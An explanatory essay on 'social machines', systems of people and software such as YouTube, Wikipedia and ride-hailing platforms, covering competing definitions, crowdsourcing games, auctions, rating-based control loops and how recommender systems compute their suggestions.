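# Social machines: when networks of people and software act as autonomous agents

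## What a social machine is

A social machine is a system in which people carry out some of the steps and an infrastructure, today usually a digital platform, connects them. YouTube is one example. Suppose someone watches a video about repairing bicycles to the end and ignores the next two suggestions. YouTube's recommender system, the software that chooses which videos to show each user, records how long the person watched and which suggestions they clicked or ignored. It uses that record, together with the records of many other people, to choose videos for users who don't know the first viewer. When it shows the bicycle video to one of them, it records that person's response too.

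The first viewer in effect sorted videos for strangers, though nobody had asked them to. In *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) point out that the system could not produce personal recommendations without such contributions. They also make the much stronger claim that the software and its users together recommend the videos, and together form an agent (a system that chooses among actions that affect its environment) with goals of its own. Whether that is right depends partly on what "social machine" means, and the people who use the term disagree about that.

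### The parts

Cristianini and colleagues define a machine as an apparatus of specialised parts that interact to do a particular kind of work. The parts can be hydraulic, electrical or mechanical. In a social machine, some of them are human beings, called participants. Anyone who performs a step is a participant, including the bicycle enthusiast, even if they have not agreed to take part or do not know the machine exists.

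The infrastructure gives participants a standard way of interacting, which limits what they can do and say. On a ballot paper, for example, a voter can mark a name, but reservations written in the margin are not counted. This restriction lets officials add up millions of votes. Digital infrastructure is usually called a platform. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) adopts a description from media studies, in which a platform is a programmable digital architecture for organising interactions between users, including companies and public bodies. The platform is distinct from its operator, the organisation that runs it and can change its software. Google, which operates YouTube, can rewrite the recommender but cannot decide what viewers will enjoy.

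The micro level is the behaviour of individual participants, such as one person's choice of video, and the macro level is the behaviour of the whole, such as the site coming to favour longer videos. The macro level depends on what each participant does, which depends in turn on the software and on everyone else, so explaining either level soon involves the other.

### Before computers

A social machine does not need a computer. Cristianini and Scantamburlo's plainest example is the moving assembly line. A product passes through a row of workstations, where machines or people each repeat the same operation in the same way. People do the jobs that are hard to automate. It doesn't matter who does a job as long as the result is the same and on time, and workers don't need to know what the whole line achieves. This arrangement can be very effective. In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, an earlier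 draft of the 2021 argument, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo cite Ford's Model T, whose production time fell from 12 hours to about 90 minutes.

A bureaucracy works in a similar way, with paper in place of the conveyor belt. A post office or a bank divides its work into routine tasks, and its clerks interact by passing structured forms to one another under rules about who handles what. A clerk has a little room for judgement but cannot determine how the office as a whole behaves, and may not even know how it does. The sociologist Max Weber had already likened bureaucracy to a machine, because he thought a fully developed bureaucracy differed from other organisations in the way that machine production differs from production without machines.

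Other writers choose less grim examples. In *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines*, Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues (2019) point to the Oxford English Dictionary, whose editors have relied since 1857 on volunteers who answer public appeals for examples of how people use words. The basic way of contributing has not changed, so they reason that if the dictionary is a social machine now, it was one in 1857. The choice of example reflects part of the disagreement discussed below, because the dictionary's readers chose to take part, unlike assembly-line workers, whose employer assigns them their places and tasks.

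Smart, O'Hara and Hall, in *Applying Mechanical Philosophy to Web Science*, would exclude all of these cases. They reserve the term for online systems, in which at least some of the interactions between the parts run over internet protocols. This looks more like a decision about what web scientists should study than a discovery about machines, since a clerk's position in an office hardly changes when the paper form becomes a web form. But a web platform can include billions of participants and move information between them almost instantly, and Shadbolt and colleagues think a quantitative difference that large becomes a difference in kind.

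### How the term changed

The phrase "social machine" is older than the web. Shadbolt and colleagues found it in the title of an 1846 book, in which Captain William Allen proposed to improve the morals of schools, manufacturing districts, the military and prisons by having the members of each community judge one another. He thought that people who hand out awards are easily fooled, while comrades see nearly everything. In 1968 the novelist Norman Mailer used "social machine" as an insult for a future that would remove all human conflict.

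The modern use of the term begins with *Weaving the Web* (1999), by Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, and Mark Fischetti. They hoped that computers would help create social machines on the web in which "the people do the creative work and the machine does the administration." Their hope was also about power, because they expected people at large to gain the ability to invent new social processes.

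Ten years later, Hendler and Berners-Lee (2009), in *From the Semantic Web to social machines*, described Wikipedia and Facebook as very early social machines that worked mostly in isolation from one another. They argued that no single set of social rules would suit every community, so communities needed tools to build, share and adapt their own social machines. They expected good designs to emerge through trial and use. Much of the paper concerns the technology this would take, such as machine-readable records of where information came from and what its owner permits others to do with it. The paper hardly considers the operator as a party with its own interests. It envisions social machines built by the people who take part in them.

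Many actual platforms do not fit this neat division of labour. Madaan, Nurse and colleagues (2018), in *A Storm in an IoT Cup*, call the 1999 definition "normative, optimistic and flawed", largely because in many systems the humans do the routine work and the machine does the creative part. In 2013 the organisers of a workshop at the WWW conference, *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines #socm2013*, had already dropped the division and wrote more broadly of entities "governed by both computational and social processes." Smart and colleagues list eight accounts from the research literature that are hard to reconcile. On one of them a social machine is a problem-solving system, on another it is a task or process rather than an object, and on a third it is software that interacts well with other software, with no role for people. Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues, in *Characterising Social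 Machines*, the opening chapter of their book, argue that a definition would do more harm than good, given how quickly the technology and its uses change. They instead offer ten features of machines. For instance, a machine does work, has parts, is coherent enough to deserve a name, and usually has a purpose. In their view, people will be tempted to call a use of digital technology a social machine if it shares a good number of the ten.

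### Whose purpose?

The item about purpose has caused the most trouble. Shadbolt and colleagues, whose book came out of SOCIAM, a British research project that ran from 2012 to 2018, insist that people in a social machine are "not components, but participants." They avoid the word "user" because, in their view, the participants drive the interactions and the machine changes as their aspirations change. Participants can also generally leave the machine.

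On this participant-centred view, a platform is distinct from the social machines that use it. The platform carries communication for any purpose, while a social machine takes its purpose from the people in it. Twitter could therefore host many thousands of social machines at once, and a single social machine can span several platforms. During the 2016 Louisiana floods, for example, leisure-boat owners who became known as the Cajun Navy located stranded people through a Facebook group and coordinated the rescues with a location-sharing app and a walkie-talkie app. The boat owners supplied the purpose, flood rescue, which was not part of Facebook's design.

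Cristianini and his co-authors attribute the purpose to the system as a whole. Cristianini and Scantamburlo write that participants can pursue their own ends while constraints on their actions steer the collective result towards the machine's goal. The 2021 paper identifies the purpose of such a system with the net effect of its choices, so nobody has to have that purpose in mind. For example, a viewer wants something good to watch, but the recommender and its viewers together may be maximising viewing time or advertising revenue. Cristianini and his co-authors give participants no more control over the whole than cogs have over a machine, which is very different from how the SOCIAM group describes social machines.

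Still, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Shadbolt and colleagues accept that participants' intentions need not match the machine's purpose, and that some people join in just because they enjoy it. Cristianini and colleagues accept that some participants are willing and aware. The two camps seem to differ on what happens when participants' intentions conflict with the machine's purpose. In the participant-centred picture, people who dislike what a machine does can put it to another use or let it decline by leaving. In the system-centred picture, one viewer's departure has almost no effect, and the machine continues to draw in others.

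Smart and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the SOCIAM book, take a more deflationary position. They suggest that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, but that what it is for depends on what one wants to explain, not on a goal the system has in itself. Someone explaining how YouTube arrives at its recommendations will pick out different people and programs as the relevant parts than someone explaining how a group of fans on the same site manages to subtitle a foreign series within hours.

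This is awkward for anyone who wants to credit a recommender and its users with goals of their own. Cristianini and colleagues can reply that they call a system goal-driven only if it does better than random choice at bringing about some outcome. That can be measured, although someone still has to choose the outcome.

### Wikipedia, reCAPTCHA and YouTube

The choice of definition hardly matters for Wikipedia. People write the articles and the software keeps track of the versions, as Berners-Lee hoped. Shadbolt and colleagues place it among the most social of social machines because it cannot run unless participants engage with one another, through discussion, argument and occasional edit wars. Cristianini and Scantamburlo also include it, because its participants work under tight rules through shared software without executing instructions. One camp attributes the purpose to the editors and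 the other to the system as a whole, but these purposes coincide because most editors presumably want an encyclopaedia.

The two definitions classify reCAPTCHA differently. In the original version, website visitors typed out distorted words to prove that they were human. Many of these were words from scanned books that text-recognition software had failed to read, and the service combined many visitors' answers to digitise the books. People did the clerical work, which reverses the roles in the 1999 definition. Shadbolt and colleagues count reCAPTCHA as a social machine, but only in the least social group, where the technology combines people's contributions whatever those people intend or know. The arrangement reminds them of Aristotle's description of slaves as living tools. They conclude that researchers gain little by treating such systems as social machines and would do better with other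 methods. reCAPTCHA fits the system-centred definition almost perfectly, because people perform a step that the software cannot, through an interface that allows them to do almost nothing else, and the machine works whether or not they understand it.

YouTube is the hardest case to classify and the most important one here. People who upload videos fit the 1999 definition well enough, since they create the videos and the site stores and delivers them. Viewers, however, seem to create nothing. Smart and colleagues report a fair degree of consensus that a system is not a social machine if its users only browse or consume without contributing anything. They also list YouTube among the systems that researchers have studied as social machines, presumably because users upload and share videos. Cristianini and colleagues, by contrast, treat viewers as full participants, because the system bases its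 recommendations on their many small choices.

Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether watching contributes anything. Smart and colleagues propose that a person must interact causally with at least one other part of the same mechanism. A viewer whose watch time alters what the recommender shows to others seems to pass this test. Their exclusion of mere browsers makes sense for a website where reading leaves no trace, but very little browsing is like that on a site run by a recommender. So even on an account from the SOCIAM side, there is a decent case for including viewers.

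The viewers cannot pass the further test that Shadbolt and colleagues care about, communication between people. Two strangers can shape what appears on each other's screens for years without exchanging a word. Anyone who thinks a machine is social because the people in it talk to one another will say that nothing social is happening.

Whether YouTube's viewers count as part of the machine changes how a sudden craze for a video is described. Under the narrower definition, which leaves them out, YouTube is a piece of software with an audience, and the craze is an effect the software has on that audience. The wider definition includes the viewers, so the craze is part of the system's own behaviour, produced partly by people whom the operator does not employ and cannot instruct. The claim that YouTube's recommender and its users form a single agent makes sense only under the wider definition.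 That is a good reason to use this definition when examining the claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is true.

### Neighbouring ideas

Several older concepts overlap with that of the social machine. The broadest is the sociotechnical system, a term from 1960s research on organisations. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Human-Machine Networks*, summarise it as the view that an organisation is a complex of people and technology that aims at given goals. A hospital, with its staff and scanners, is a sociotechnical system even if the staff settle most things in informal conversation. A social machine also needs an infrastructure that standardises how the participants interact.

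Tsvetkova and colleagues use their own term, "human-machine network", for people and machines whose interactions achieve more than their separate efforts would. They require the machines to transform what passes through them, so they have little interest in telephone and email networks, which mostly just transmit. Most of their examples, such as online markets and social media, would also be good examples of social machines. But they focus on the interactions inside the network, aiming to design better ones, whereas Cristianini and colleagues focus on how a social machine behaves as a whole.

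Collective intelligence is harder to define, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo list it among the popular ideas that overlap with theirs. One workable distinction is that collective intelligence is something a group may or may not display, while a social machine is an arrangement of people and equipment, which can exist without that intelligence. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, for example, crowds on the internet, prominently on the forum 4chan, tried to identify the bombers, and Shadbolt and colleagues describe the results as bordering on farce.

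Actor-network theory, which owes much to the sociologist Bruno Latour, goes further than any of these. It treats both humans and non-humans as "actants" and, on principle, analyses them in the same way. Shadbolt and colleagues reject this because it defeats the purpose of combining "social" with "machine". An actor network may contain no people, and they doubt that such a network would count as a social machine unless people had somehow brought it about. Smart and colleagues are less sure, and allow that a community of social robots coordinating over a network might also count.

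## How tasks, games, auctions and ratings make many people work as one system

Cristianini and Scantamburlo distinguish social machines that instruct their participants, and reward them for complying, from those that let participants pursue their own ends under suitable rules. Unlike a factory owner directing assembly-line workers, YouTube's operator cannot give its viewers orders. Paid online tasks are the clearest example of instruction. Games, auctions and ratings rely on rules, although a rating that decides whether someone keeps their job can feel like an order.

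### Paid tasks

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small jobs for small payments. A company that wants labels for a million photos can post them as tasks, with instructions, a time limit and a price, and can require workers to pass a test first. A worker accepts a task, types the label and collects the money. Other typical tasks are typing out handwritten receipts, rating items and answering questions. Cristianini and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that more than 2,000 people were working on the site at any given time.

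The company's software can post tasks and collect answers through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program requests something from another, so the company does not have to deal with the workers itself. For the programmer, requesting a photo label from a person then looks much like requesting the temperature from a weather sensor. This is convenient, but the worker often can't tell what the label is for, or which other people and programs are working on the same job.

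Cristianini and colleagues classify both the workers and the machine as a whole as heteronomous, meaning that someone outside chooses their actions. This seems slightly too strong for the workers, who choose which tasks to accept, though they have little left to decide once they have accepted one.

The company still has to decide how many workers should see each photo and what to do when two of them disagree. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2016) proposes to automate this planning with a "crowdsourcing compiler". An ordinary compiler translates a programmer's code into elementary operations that a particular computer can perform, so the programmer doesn't have to decide, for instance, where in memory to keep each piece of data. With a crowdsourcing compiler, the programmer would state the goal of a job shared by people and computers, and the compiler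 would work out which parts to give to each, whether to attract the people with money, recognition or entertainment, and how to combine their contributions. Given the million photos, it might let software label the clear ones, send each blurry one to three workers and accept any label that two of them agree on.

Chen and colleagues called this a "blue sky" proposal and thought a fully general version might be unattainable, but they saw first steps toward it, including the programming system AutoMan. Cristianini and Scantamburlo explain that an AutoMan programmer sets options such as the budget and quality control, and can then call on people almost as easily as on an ordinary function.

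Chen and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that successful crowdsourcing projects were so alike, since a compiler could build on what they had in common. Labelling images and correcting an encyclopaedia, for instance, both split into tiny pieces that many people can work on at once with hardly any coordination. But the projects may be alike because crowdsourcing only works for such jobs, or because people tried the easy ones first. Planning a wedding doesn't split up this way, because the choice of venue affects nearly everything else. A compiler for jobs like that would need a general method for programming a social machine, which researchers do not have.

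### A guessing game that labels pictures

In 2003 software could not reliably tell what a picture showed, and paying people to label every image on the web would have been very expensive. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes a game in which people did this work for fun.

In the ESP game, a server pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same picture. Each player types guesses but cannot see the other's guesses or exchange messages. As soon as both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next picture. They have two and a half minutes, and agreeing on 15 pictures earns a large bonus. The game tells them only to "think like each other", which is why it is named after extrasensory perception. It never asks them to describe the pictures.

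Suppose the picture shows a dog on a beach. One player thinks the partner is 60% likely to type "dog", 40% likely to type "beach" and 5% likely to type "Labrador". (These can add up to more than 100% because players may type several words.) A guess scores only if the partner types the same word, and every guess takes time, so the player should type "dog" first, then "beach". The player's own view of the best description doesn't matter, so even a dog breeder who finds "Labrador" more accurate should start with "dog".

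The partner also tries to guess the word that the other player is most likely to type. All each player knows about the other is that they are looking at the same picture, so the best guess is a word that the picture suggests to most people, which is usually a decent label. The server records the word they agree on as the picture's label.

This reasoning depends on the picture being the only thing the players have in common. If every player had read a website that advised typing "a" for every picture, "a" would be the word a partner was most likely to type, so typing it would be everyone's best move. Players would then earn points for worthless labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish therefore made it hard to agree on a strategy. The server starts games only every 30 seconds, so that friends who log in together aren't paired, and it refuses to pair two players with the same internet address. If the time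 players need to agree drops suddenly, it may mean that many of them share a strategy, and the server can then pair people with recordings of earlier games in which nobody typed "a".

Even honest players would keep typing "dog" for the same picture if they could, so once a pair agrees on a word, it becomes taboo for that picture and the next pair has to find another. Later labels therefore tend to be more specific. When pairs keep passing on a picture because they can't think of anything new, the server retires it.

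The game went online on 9 August 2003. By 10 December, 13,630 people had played it and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, just over four per image. More than 80% of the players had played on more than one day, and 33 people had played more than 1,000 games each.

The labels were good. Von Ahn and Dabbish searched for images using ten randomly chosen labels, including "car", "dog" and "smiling", and every result fitted its label. Fifteen people who had not played the game then looked at 20 images with six labels each. On average, they would have used about five of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they thought that fewer than 2% of the labels were unrelated to the image. Another 15 people wrote their own descriptions, and their three most common words for each image were always among the game's labels. These tests were small, and the 20 images all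 had more than five labels already, so the sample may have left out pictures that players found hard to agree on.

Von Ahn and Dabbish projected that 5,000 people playing the game could label more than 400 million images in a month. Pairs of players averaged 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 2,500 pairs playing around the clock would produce about 14 million labels a day, enough to give each of the 425 million images that Google then indexed one label within 31 days. Later papers report this projection as a result. Cristianini and Scantamburlo write that von Ahn and Dabbish "found" it, and Cristianini and colleagues attribute it to experiments.

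The actual game was far smaller. At 3.89 labels a minute, the 1.27 million labels correspond to about 5,400 hours of play by pairs over four months, so on average fewer than four people were playing at any moment. Hoping for 5,000 players was not absurd, since von Ahn and Dabbish once counted 107,000 people on Yahoo! Games on a weekday afternoon. But the projection requires 5,000 players around the clock, which means many more than 5,000 individuals. Around the time Google took up the game in 2006, von Ahn was still saying that 5,000 simultaneous players could label all of Google's images, and he then expected it to take two months, according to Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help*.

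The same approach works for other kinds of data. *Games with a Purpose* (von Ahn, 2006) describes Peekaboom, in which one player sees a picture and a word, such as "dog", and uncovers parts of the picture until the other player guesses the word. The best move is to uncover only the dog, so the game collects data on where the dog is in the picture. Nearly 30,000 people had played about 2 million successful rounds within a year of the game's release. In both games, the designers chose the scoring so that players earn points for moves that produce useful data.

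### Auctions

The two players in an ESP game win or lose together, so they have nothing to hide from each other. Bidders in an auction compete, and each would like to hide the most they would pay, which is what the seller wants to know. The right auction rules can remove their reason to hide it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla bid for a used bicycle. Each writes down a bid without seeing the others'. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which is why this is called a second-price auction. The bicycle is worth €100 to Ana, €80 to Ben and €60 to Carla. If all three bid honestly, Ana wins and pays €80 for something worth €100 to her, a gain of €20. She cannot do better with any other bid:

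| Ana's bid | What happens | Ana's gain |
|---|---|---|
| €70 | Ben wins and pays €70 | €0 |
| €90 | Ana wins and pays €80 | €20 |
| €100 (honest) | Ana wins and pays €80 | €20 |
| €130 | Ana wins and pays €80 | €20 |

Ana's bid affects whether she wins, but Ben's bid sets the price she pays, so she can't gain by lying about what the bicycle is worth to her. Ben can't gain by lying either. To win, he would have to bid more than €100, and he would then pay €100 for a bicycle worth €80 to him.

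The same argument works for any numbers. Let *v* be what the bicycle is worth to a bidder and *h* the highest bid among the others. A winner gains *v* − *h*, whatever the winner's own bid was. If *h* is less than *v*, winning is worthwhile, and a bid of *v* wins. If *h* is greater than *v*, winning would leave the bidder worse off, and a bid of *v* doesn't win. If the two are equal, the bidder gains nothing either way. No other bid can therefore do better than an honest one, and the bidder doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do. ESP players do need to guess, because their best word depends on what their partner types.

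If the winner paid their own bid instead, Ana would want to bid just over €80, but she doesn't know what the bicycle is worth to Ben. She might bid €70, hoping he will bid no more than €65, and lose the bicycle to him even though he values it less than she does.

Ana's honest bid shows the seller that she would have paid €100, but the seller receives only €80. The rule also doesn't stop bidders from colluding. If Ben agrees not to bid, Ana pays only €60.

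Finding such rules is the subject of mechanism design, a branch of game theory. Game theorists usually take the rules of a game as given and ask how self-interested players will behave. In mechanism design, they start with the result that someone wants, here that the bicycle goes to the person who values it most, and look for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. Each of the three people has part of the information needed, and the rules have to make it worthwhile for all of them to reveal it.

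It helps to separate what people report from what they receive or pay. Chen and colleagues describe how Spliddit, a website for dividing things fairly, does this to share out the credit for a joint project. Each of four collaborators reports how the other three should split their part of the credit. Nobody's report affects their own share, so nobody gains by understating a colleague's contribution. If some division of the credit agrees with all the reports, the method always chooses it. With only three collaborators, no method can guarantee both properties, so mechanism design can also show when no suitable rules exist.

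Cristianini and colleagues use eBay as an example of a social machine that works this way. The site tends to find the user who will pay the most, even though users want to pay as little as possible and would rather not reveal their limits. They concede that people seldom use mechanism design explicitly to shape a whole social machine's behaviour.

Bidders don't always follow the theory, either, and rules that reward honest bidding are of limited use if bidders don't realise that they do. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on "sniping" programs, which bid at the last moment in online auctions. These programs work mainly because amateurs raise their bids in small steps and have no time left to respond, even if they would have gone higher. Someone who had entered their true maximum at the start would not need to react. The owners of sniping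 programs gain very little or nothing from them, but first-time bidders who lose to one become less likely to return to another auction.

### Ratings

An auction ends with the sale, but a ride-hailing platform such as Uber needs its drivers to behave well on every trip. With no supervisor in the car, it relies on passengers to rate them. Cristianini and Scantamburlo analyse this arrangement as a control loop, like the one in a thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches on the heating if the room is too cold, and then measures again.

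The same steps apply to a driver. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform's target is for every driver to average at least 4.6 stars over the last 100 trips. Passengers supply the measurement by giving one to five stars after each trip. The software compares a driver's current average of 4.7 with the target and does nothing. Then three passengers give one star each. If each of these ratings replaces a five-star rating, the average falls by 0.04 each time, to 4.58. This is below the target, so the software applies an incentive, perhaps a warning or a suspension. The driver, who needs the income, cleans the car and stops talking about politics, and the next ratings show whether this helped.

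Real platforms have used very similar rules. Cristianini and Scantamburlo quote the terms of Handy, an app for household services, which reserved the right to shut out any worker whose average rating fell below a minimum. Uber, Lyft and TaskRabbit combined customers' ratings with data the software could collect itself, such as how often a worker accepted or cancelled jobs. The incentive can also be a reward. On eBay, a top-rated seller can get about 3% more for the same item.

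Star ratings serve different purposes on film sites and ride-hailing platforms. A film site's recommender system uses them to estimate what a particular viewer will like, and it doesn't matter that tastes differ. A ride-hailing platform turns them into reputation scores and uses these to punish poor service, on the assumption that everyone judges by roughly the same standard. A passenger who gives three stars for a good but ordinary trip may not realise that this can push the driver towards suspension.

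Unlike a room, a driver also knows about the loop. Most drivers will behave well before their score drops, so the threat can work even if the platform rarely carries it out. But drivers can also look for ways to benefit themselves without serving passengers better, such as refusing short trips, and some coordinate with one another against the software.

### From drivers to citizens

In 2013 Tim O'Reilly, a Silicon Valley publisher and investor, proposed regulating society in much the same way, which he called algorithmic regulation. According to Cristianini and Scantamburlo, he wanted governments to define clear outcomes, measure in real time whether they were achieving them, and adjust the rules accordingly. His example was ride-hailing, where passengers' ratings would do the work of rules and inspections because "drivers who provide poor service are eliminated". He thought data and a reputation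 system could do this job better than any amount of government regulation.

O'Reilly's proposal adds a second feedback loop to the one that acts on drivers. If a minimum rating of 4.6 stars pushed out good drivers along with bad ones, the regulator would notice and change it. This is probably the most attractive part of the idea, since a conventional rule can stay in force for years without anyone checking whether it works.

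Cristianini and Scantamburlo found in 2019 that many of the necessary parts already existed. The Dutch city of Enschede had paid for an app that rewards people for walking and cycling. Chinese authorities were putting people who evaded taxes or refused to carry out legal duties on blacklists that could stop them from travelling on high-speed trains. Cristianini and Scantamburlo worry most about a system that covers a whole society. Drivers can leave Uber, even if they lose their income, but a state would enrol all its citizens automatically. O'Reilly also assumes that a society can say which outcomes it cares about. Most passengers and drivers agree on roughly what makes a good trip, but citizens often disagree about what the government should aim for, and a control loop cannot resolve that disagreement.

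Even when everyone agrees on the aim, measuring people's behaviour can cause trouble because they change it in response. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007) call this reactivity, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo draw on their work on university rankings. The rankings were supposed to inform the public and make universities more accountable. Universities responded by changing how they selected students, spent money and organised their work. Some hired "ranking managers" and manipulated their internal rules to move up. A ranking combines many different qualities into one number, and universities began to pursue that number for its own sake.

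Designers can't remove reactivity from a control loop, because a driver who didn't react to the score would not improve. The problem is the gap between what the score measures and what people want. Passengers can tell whether a driver is polite, but most can't tell whether the brakes are worn. If a city replaced vehicle inspections with passenger ratings, it could well end up with unsafe cars even if the drivers were very polite.

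### How Wikipedia deals with vandalism

Wikipedia also has a feedback loop, but nobody is in charge of it. Volunteer editors and small programs called bots check other people's changes against their own standards or rules and undo ("revert") apparent damage. The Signpost (2009), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, described a study in which the median time to correct vandalism was four minutes. The data suggested that patrollers watching the log of recent changes caught most of the blatant vandalism within seconds, while ordinary readers and editors found the rest by chance, sometimes much later.

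The bots are mostly simple. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that only some use machine learning, and that bots make a disproportionately large share of all edits despite being far fewer than human editors. One of the most prolific, ClueBot NG, reverts vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) uses these outages as natural experiments to study how much Wikipedia depended on the bot.

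While Wikipedia's ClueBot NG was down, bad edits lasted almost twice as long on average before someone reverted them. A significantly smaller proportion of the edits made during the outages were reverted at the time, but others eventually reverted the bad edits that had been missed. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that the rest of Wikipedia's quality control did the bot's work, but far more slowly.

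Nobody had to reassign the work, because an edit that ClueBot NG would have removed stayed on the page, where the next patroller or reader could find it. Cristianini and colleagues use the term *stigmergy* for this kind of coordination, in which participants respond to traces that others have left in a shared environment, as ants do. Tsvetkova and colleagues credit the recovery to the variety of Wikipedia's defenders, which makes one failure unlikely to stop them all. These defenders include other fully automatic bots, people with special editing tools, people using a web browser, and occasional scripts that someone runs in batches.

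Wikipedia coped without one important bot for a few weeks, but the outages don't show how it would cope if all the bots failed together, or if volunteers had to fill the gap for years. Slower correction also means that more readers see the vandalism, and a study of reverts misses any vandalism that nobody ever noticed.

Not every revert repairs damage. Bots often revert other bots, but most of these reverts are probably housekeeping rather than conflict, with one bot updating what another did long ago. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) shows that many of them come months or even years after the original edit. On the English-language Wikipedia, the median delay rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016.

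A more serious problem is that the defence against vandalism also drives away well-meaning people. Halfaker et al. identify Wikipedia's strict quality control, and the software that editors use to reject contributions, as key causes of the decline in newcomer retention. Wikipedia had introduced these measures to cope with rapid growth, but they crippled that growth. The loop is good at catching bad edits because every edit appears in a public log, but the log doesn't show when a beginner gives up. The community could in principle have changed its rules in response, but Halfaker et al. found that its formal procedures for doing so had also become resistant to change, especially when the proposals came from newer editors.

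## How recommender systems learn from their users and influence them

YouTube's viewers sort videos for one another without trying to, unlike Wikipedia's editors, who know that they are removing vandalism. Collaborative filtering, the classic way to turn this viewing into recommendations, predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of others with similar tastes.

### Filling in a table

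Suppose four people have come across some of the same videos. This invented table gives the share of each video that each person watched:

| | Bicycle repair | Wheel building | Sourdough | Fresh pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | ? | 20% | 10% |
| Emil | 100% | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| Farah | 80% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Goran | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80% |

Dana hasn't seen the video on wheel building, so the software has to predict how much of it she would watch. It can start by finding people with similar viewing figures. On the three videos Dana has seen, her figures differ from Emil's by 10, 5 and 0 points, or 5 on average. They differ from Farah's by 10 on average and from Goran's by about 73. The software leaves Goran out because his figures are so different from Dana's. Emil's are twice as close to hers as Farah's are, so his 90% for the wheel-building video counts twice as much as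 Farah's 60%. The prediction is (2 × 90 + 60) / 3 = 80%, and the software shows Dana the video.

Nobody had to tell the software that two of the videos are about bicycles. It used only the viewing figures.

On a real platform nobody can watch more than a tiny fraction of the videos, so almost the whole table is empty and two users may have no video in common. Matrix factorisation gets round this by describing each user and each video with a short list of numbers, called factors, and predicting the missing entries from those:

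*r̂*(*u*, *i*) = *p*₁(*u*) *q*₁(*i*) + *p*₂(*u*) *q*₂(*i*) + … + *pₖ*(*u*) *qₖ*(*i*)

Here *u* is a user, *i* is a video, and *r̂*(*u*, *i*) is the predicted share of the video that the user will watch. There are *k* factors. The number *p*₁(*u*) measures how strongly the user responds to the first factor, *q*₁(*i*) measures how much of it the video has, and so on up to *k*. Suppose there are two factors, which happen to correspond to bicycles and cooking. If Dana's numbers are 0.9 and 0.2 and the wheel-building video's are 0.8 and 0.1, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, or 74% of the video.

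The software finds these numbers by starting with random ones and adjusting them, a little at a time, to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ [*r*(*u*, *i*) − *r̂*(*u*, *i*)]² + *λ* × (sum of the squares of all the *p*s and *q*s)

The first part covers the entries already in the table. It takes the difference between the share that somebody watched, *r*(*u*, *i*), and the prediction, and squares it so that big mistakes count for more. The second part discourages very large factors, which might fit a few odd views perfectly and predict everything else badly. Engineers choose *λ*, a small positive number, to set how strongly it does this. They don't choose what the factors mean, so a factor may correspond to bicycles, or to something that viewers respond to but nobody has a word for.

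### From millions of posts to one screen

The sum of products in the formula is called a dot product, and large platforms still use it, though neural networks now compute its inputs. According to the documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its For You feed, the software first fetches what the user recently liked, replied to and shared, and whom they follow. It then gathers candidates, the posts it might show, including recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find others, it turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and takes the posts whose lists have the highest dot products with the user's. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen, or from blocked accounts.

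A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in each of 15 ways. These include liking it, replying, lingering on it and following the author, but also muting the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, positive for welcome responses and negative for unwelcome ones, and adds up the results. The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In this invented example a like always has a weight of 1 and a report a weight of −100:

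| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score if a reply has weight 10 | Score if a reply has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Political insult | 4% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.44 | −0.01 |

The system ranks the insult first under the larger weight, because people will argue with it, and the photo first under the smaller weight, even though the posts and the user are the same.

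The software then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It sorts the posts, makes a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence, and shows the highest-scoring ones. X's engineers removed every hand-designed feature and most rules of thumb. The transformer works out what is relevant from users' past actions.

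Other large feeds do roughly the same job. *GoalRank* (2025) describes a short-video platform with over half a billion daily users, where one stage picks 120 candidates out of millions and the next chooses six of them to show.

YouTube's recommender system has changed a good deal since its engineers published a well-known account of it in 2016. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) explains how YouTube now uses an adapted language model to find videos to consider recommending. Each video gets a short code based on its sound, images and text, and on which other videos people watch along with it. The model takes a user's watch history and produces the codes of videos the user might click next, much as a chatbot produces the next word. Fewer than 5% of the codes it produces match no real video. The training examples are still videos that people clicked, so the model still depends on what other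 viewers did.

*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes two pieces of software that work together in the later steps at YouTube. A large model predicts responses such as a click, a save or a dismissal. A second, usually smaller component uses these predictions to choose what to do, for example whether to send someone a notification. Engineers train this component by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward.

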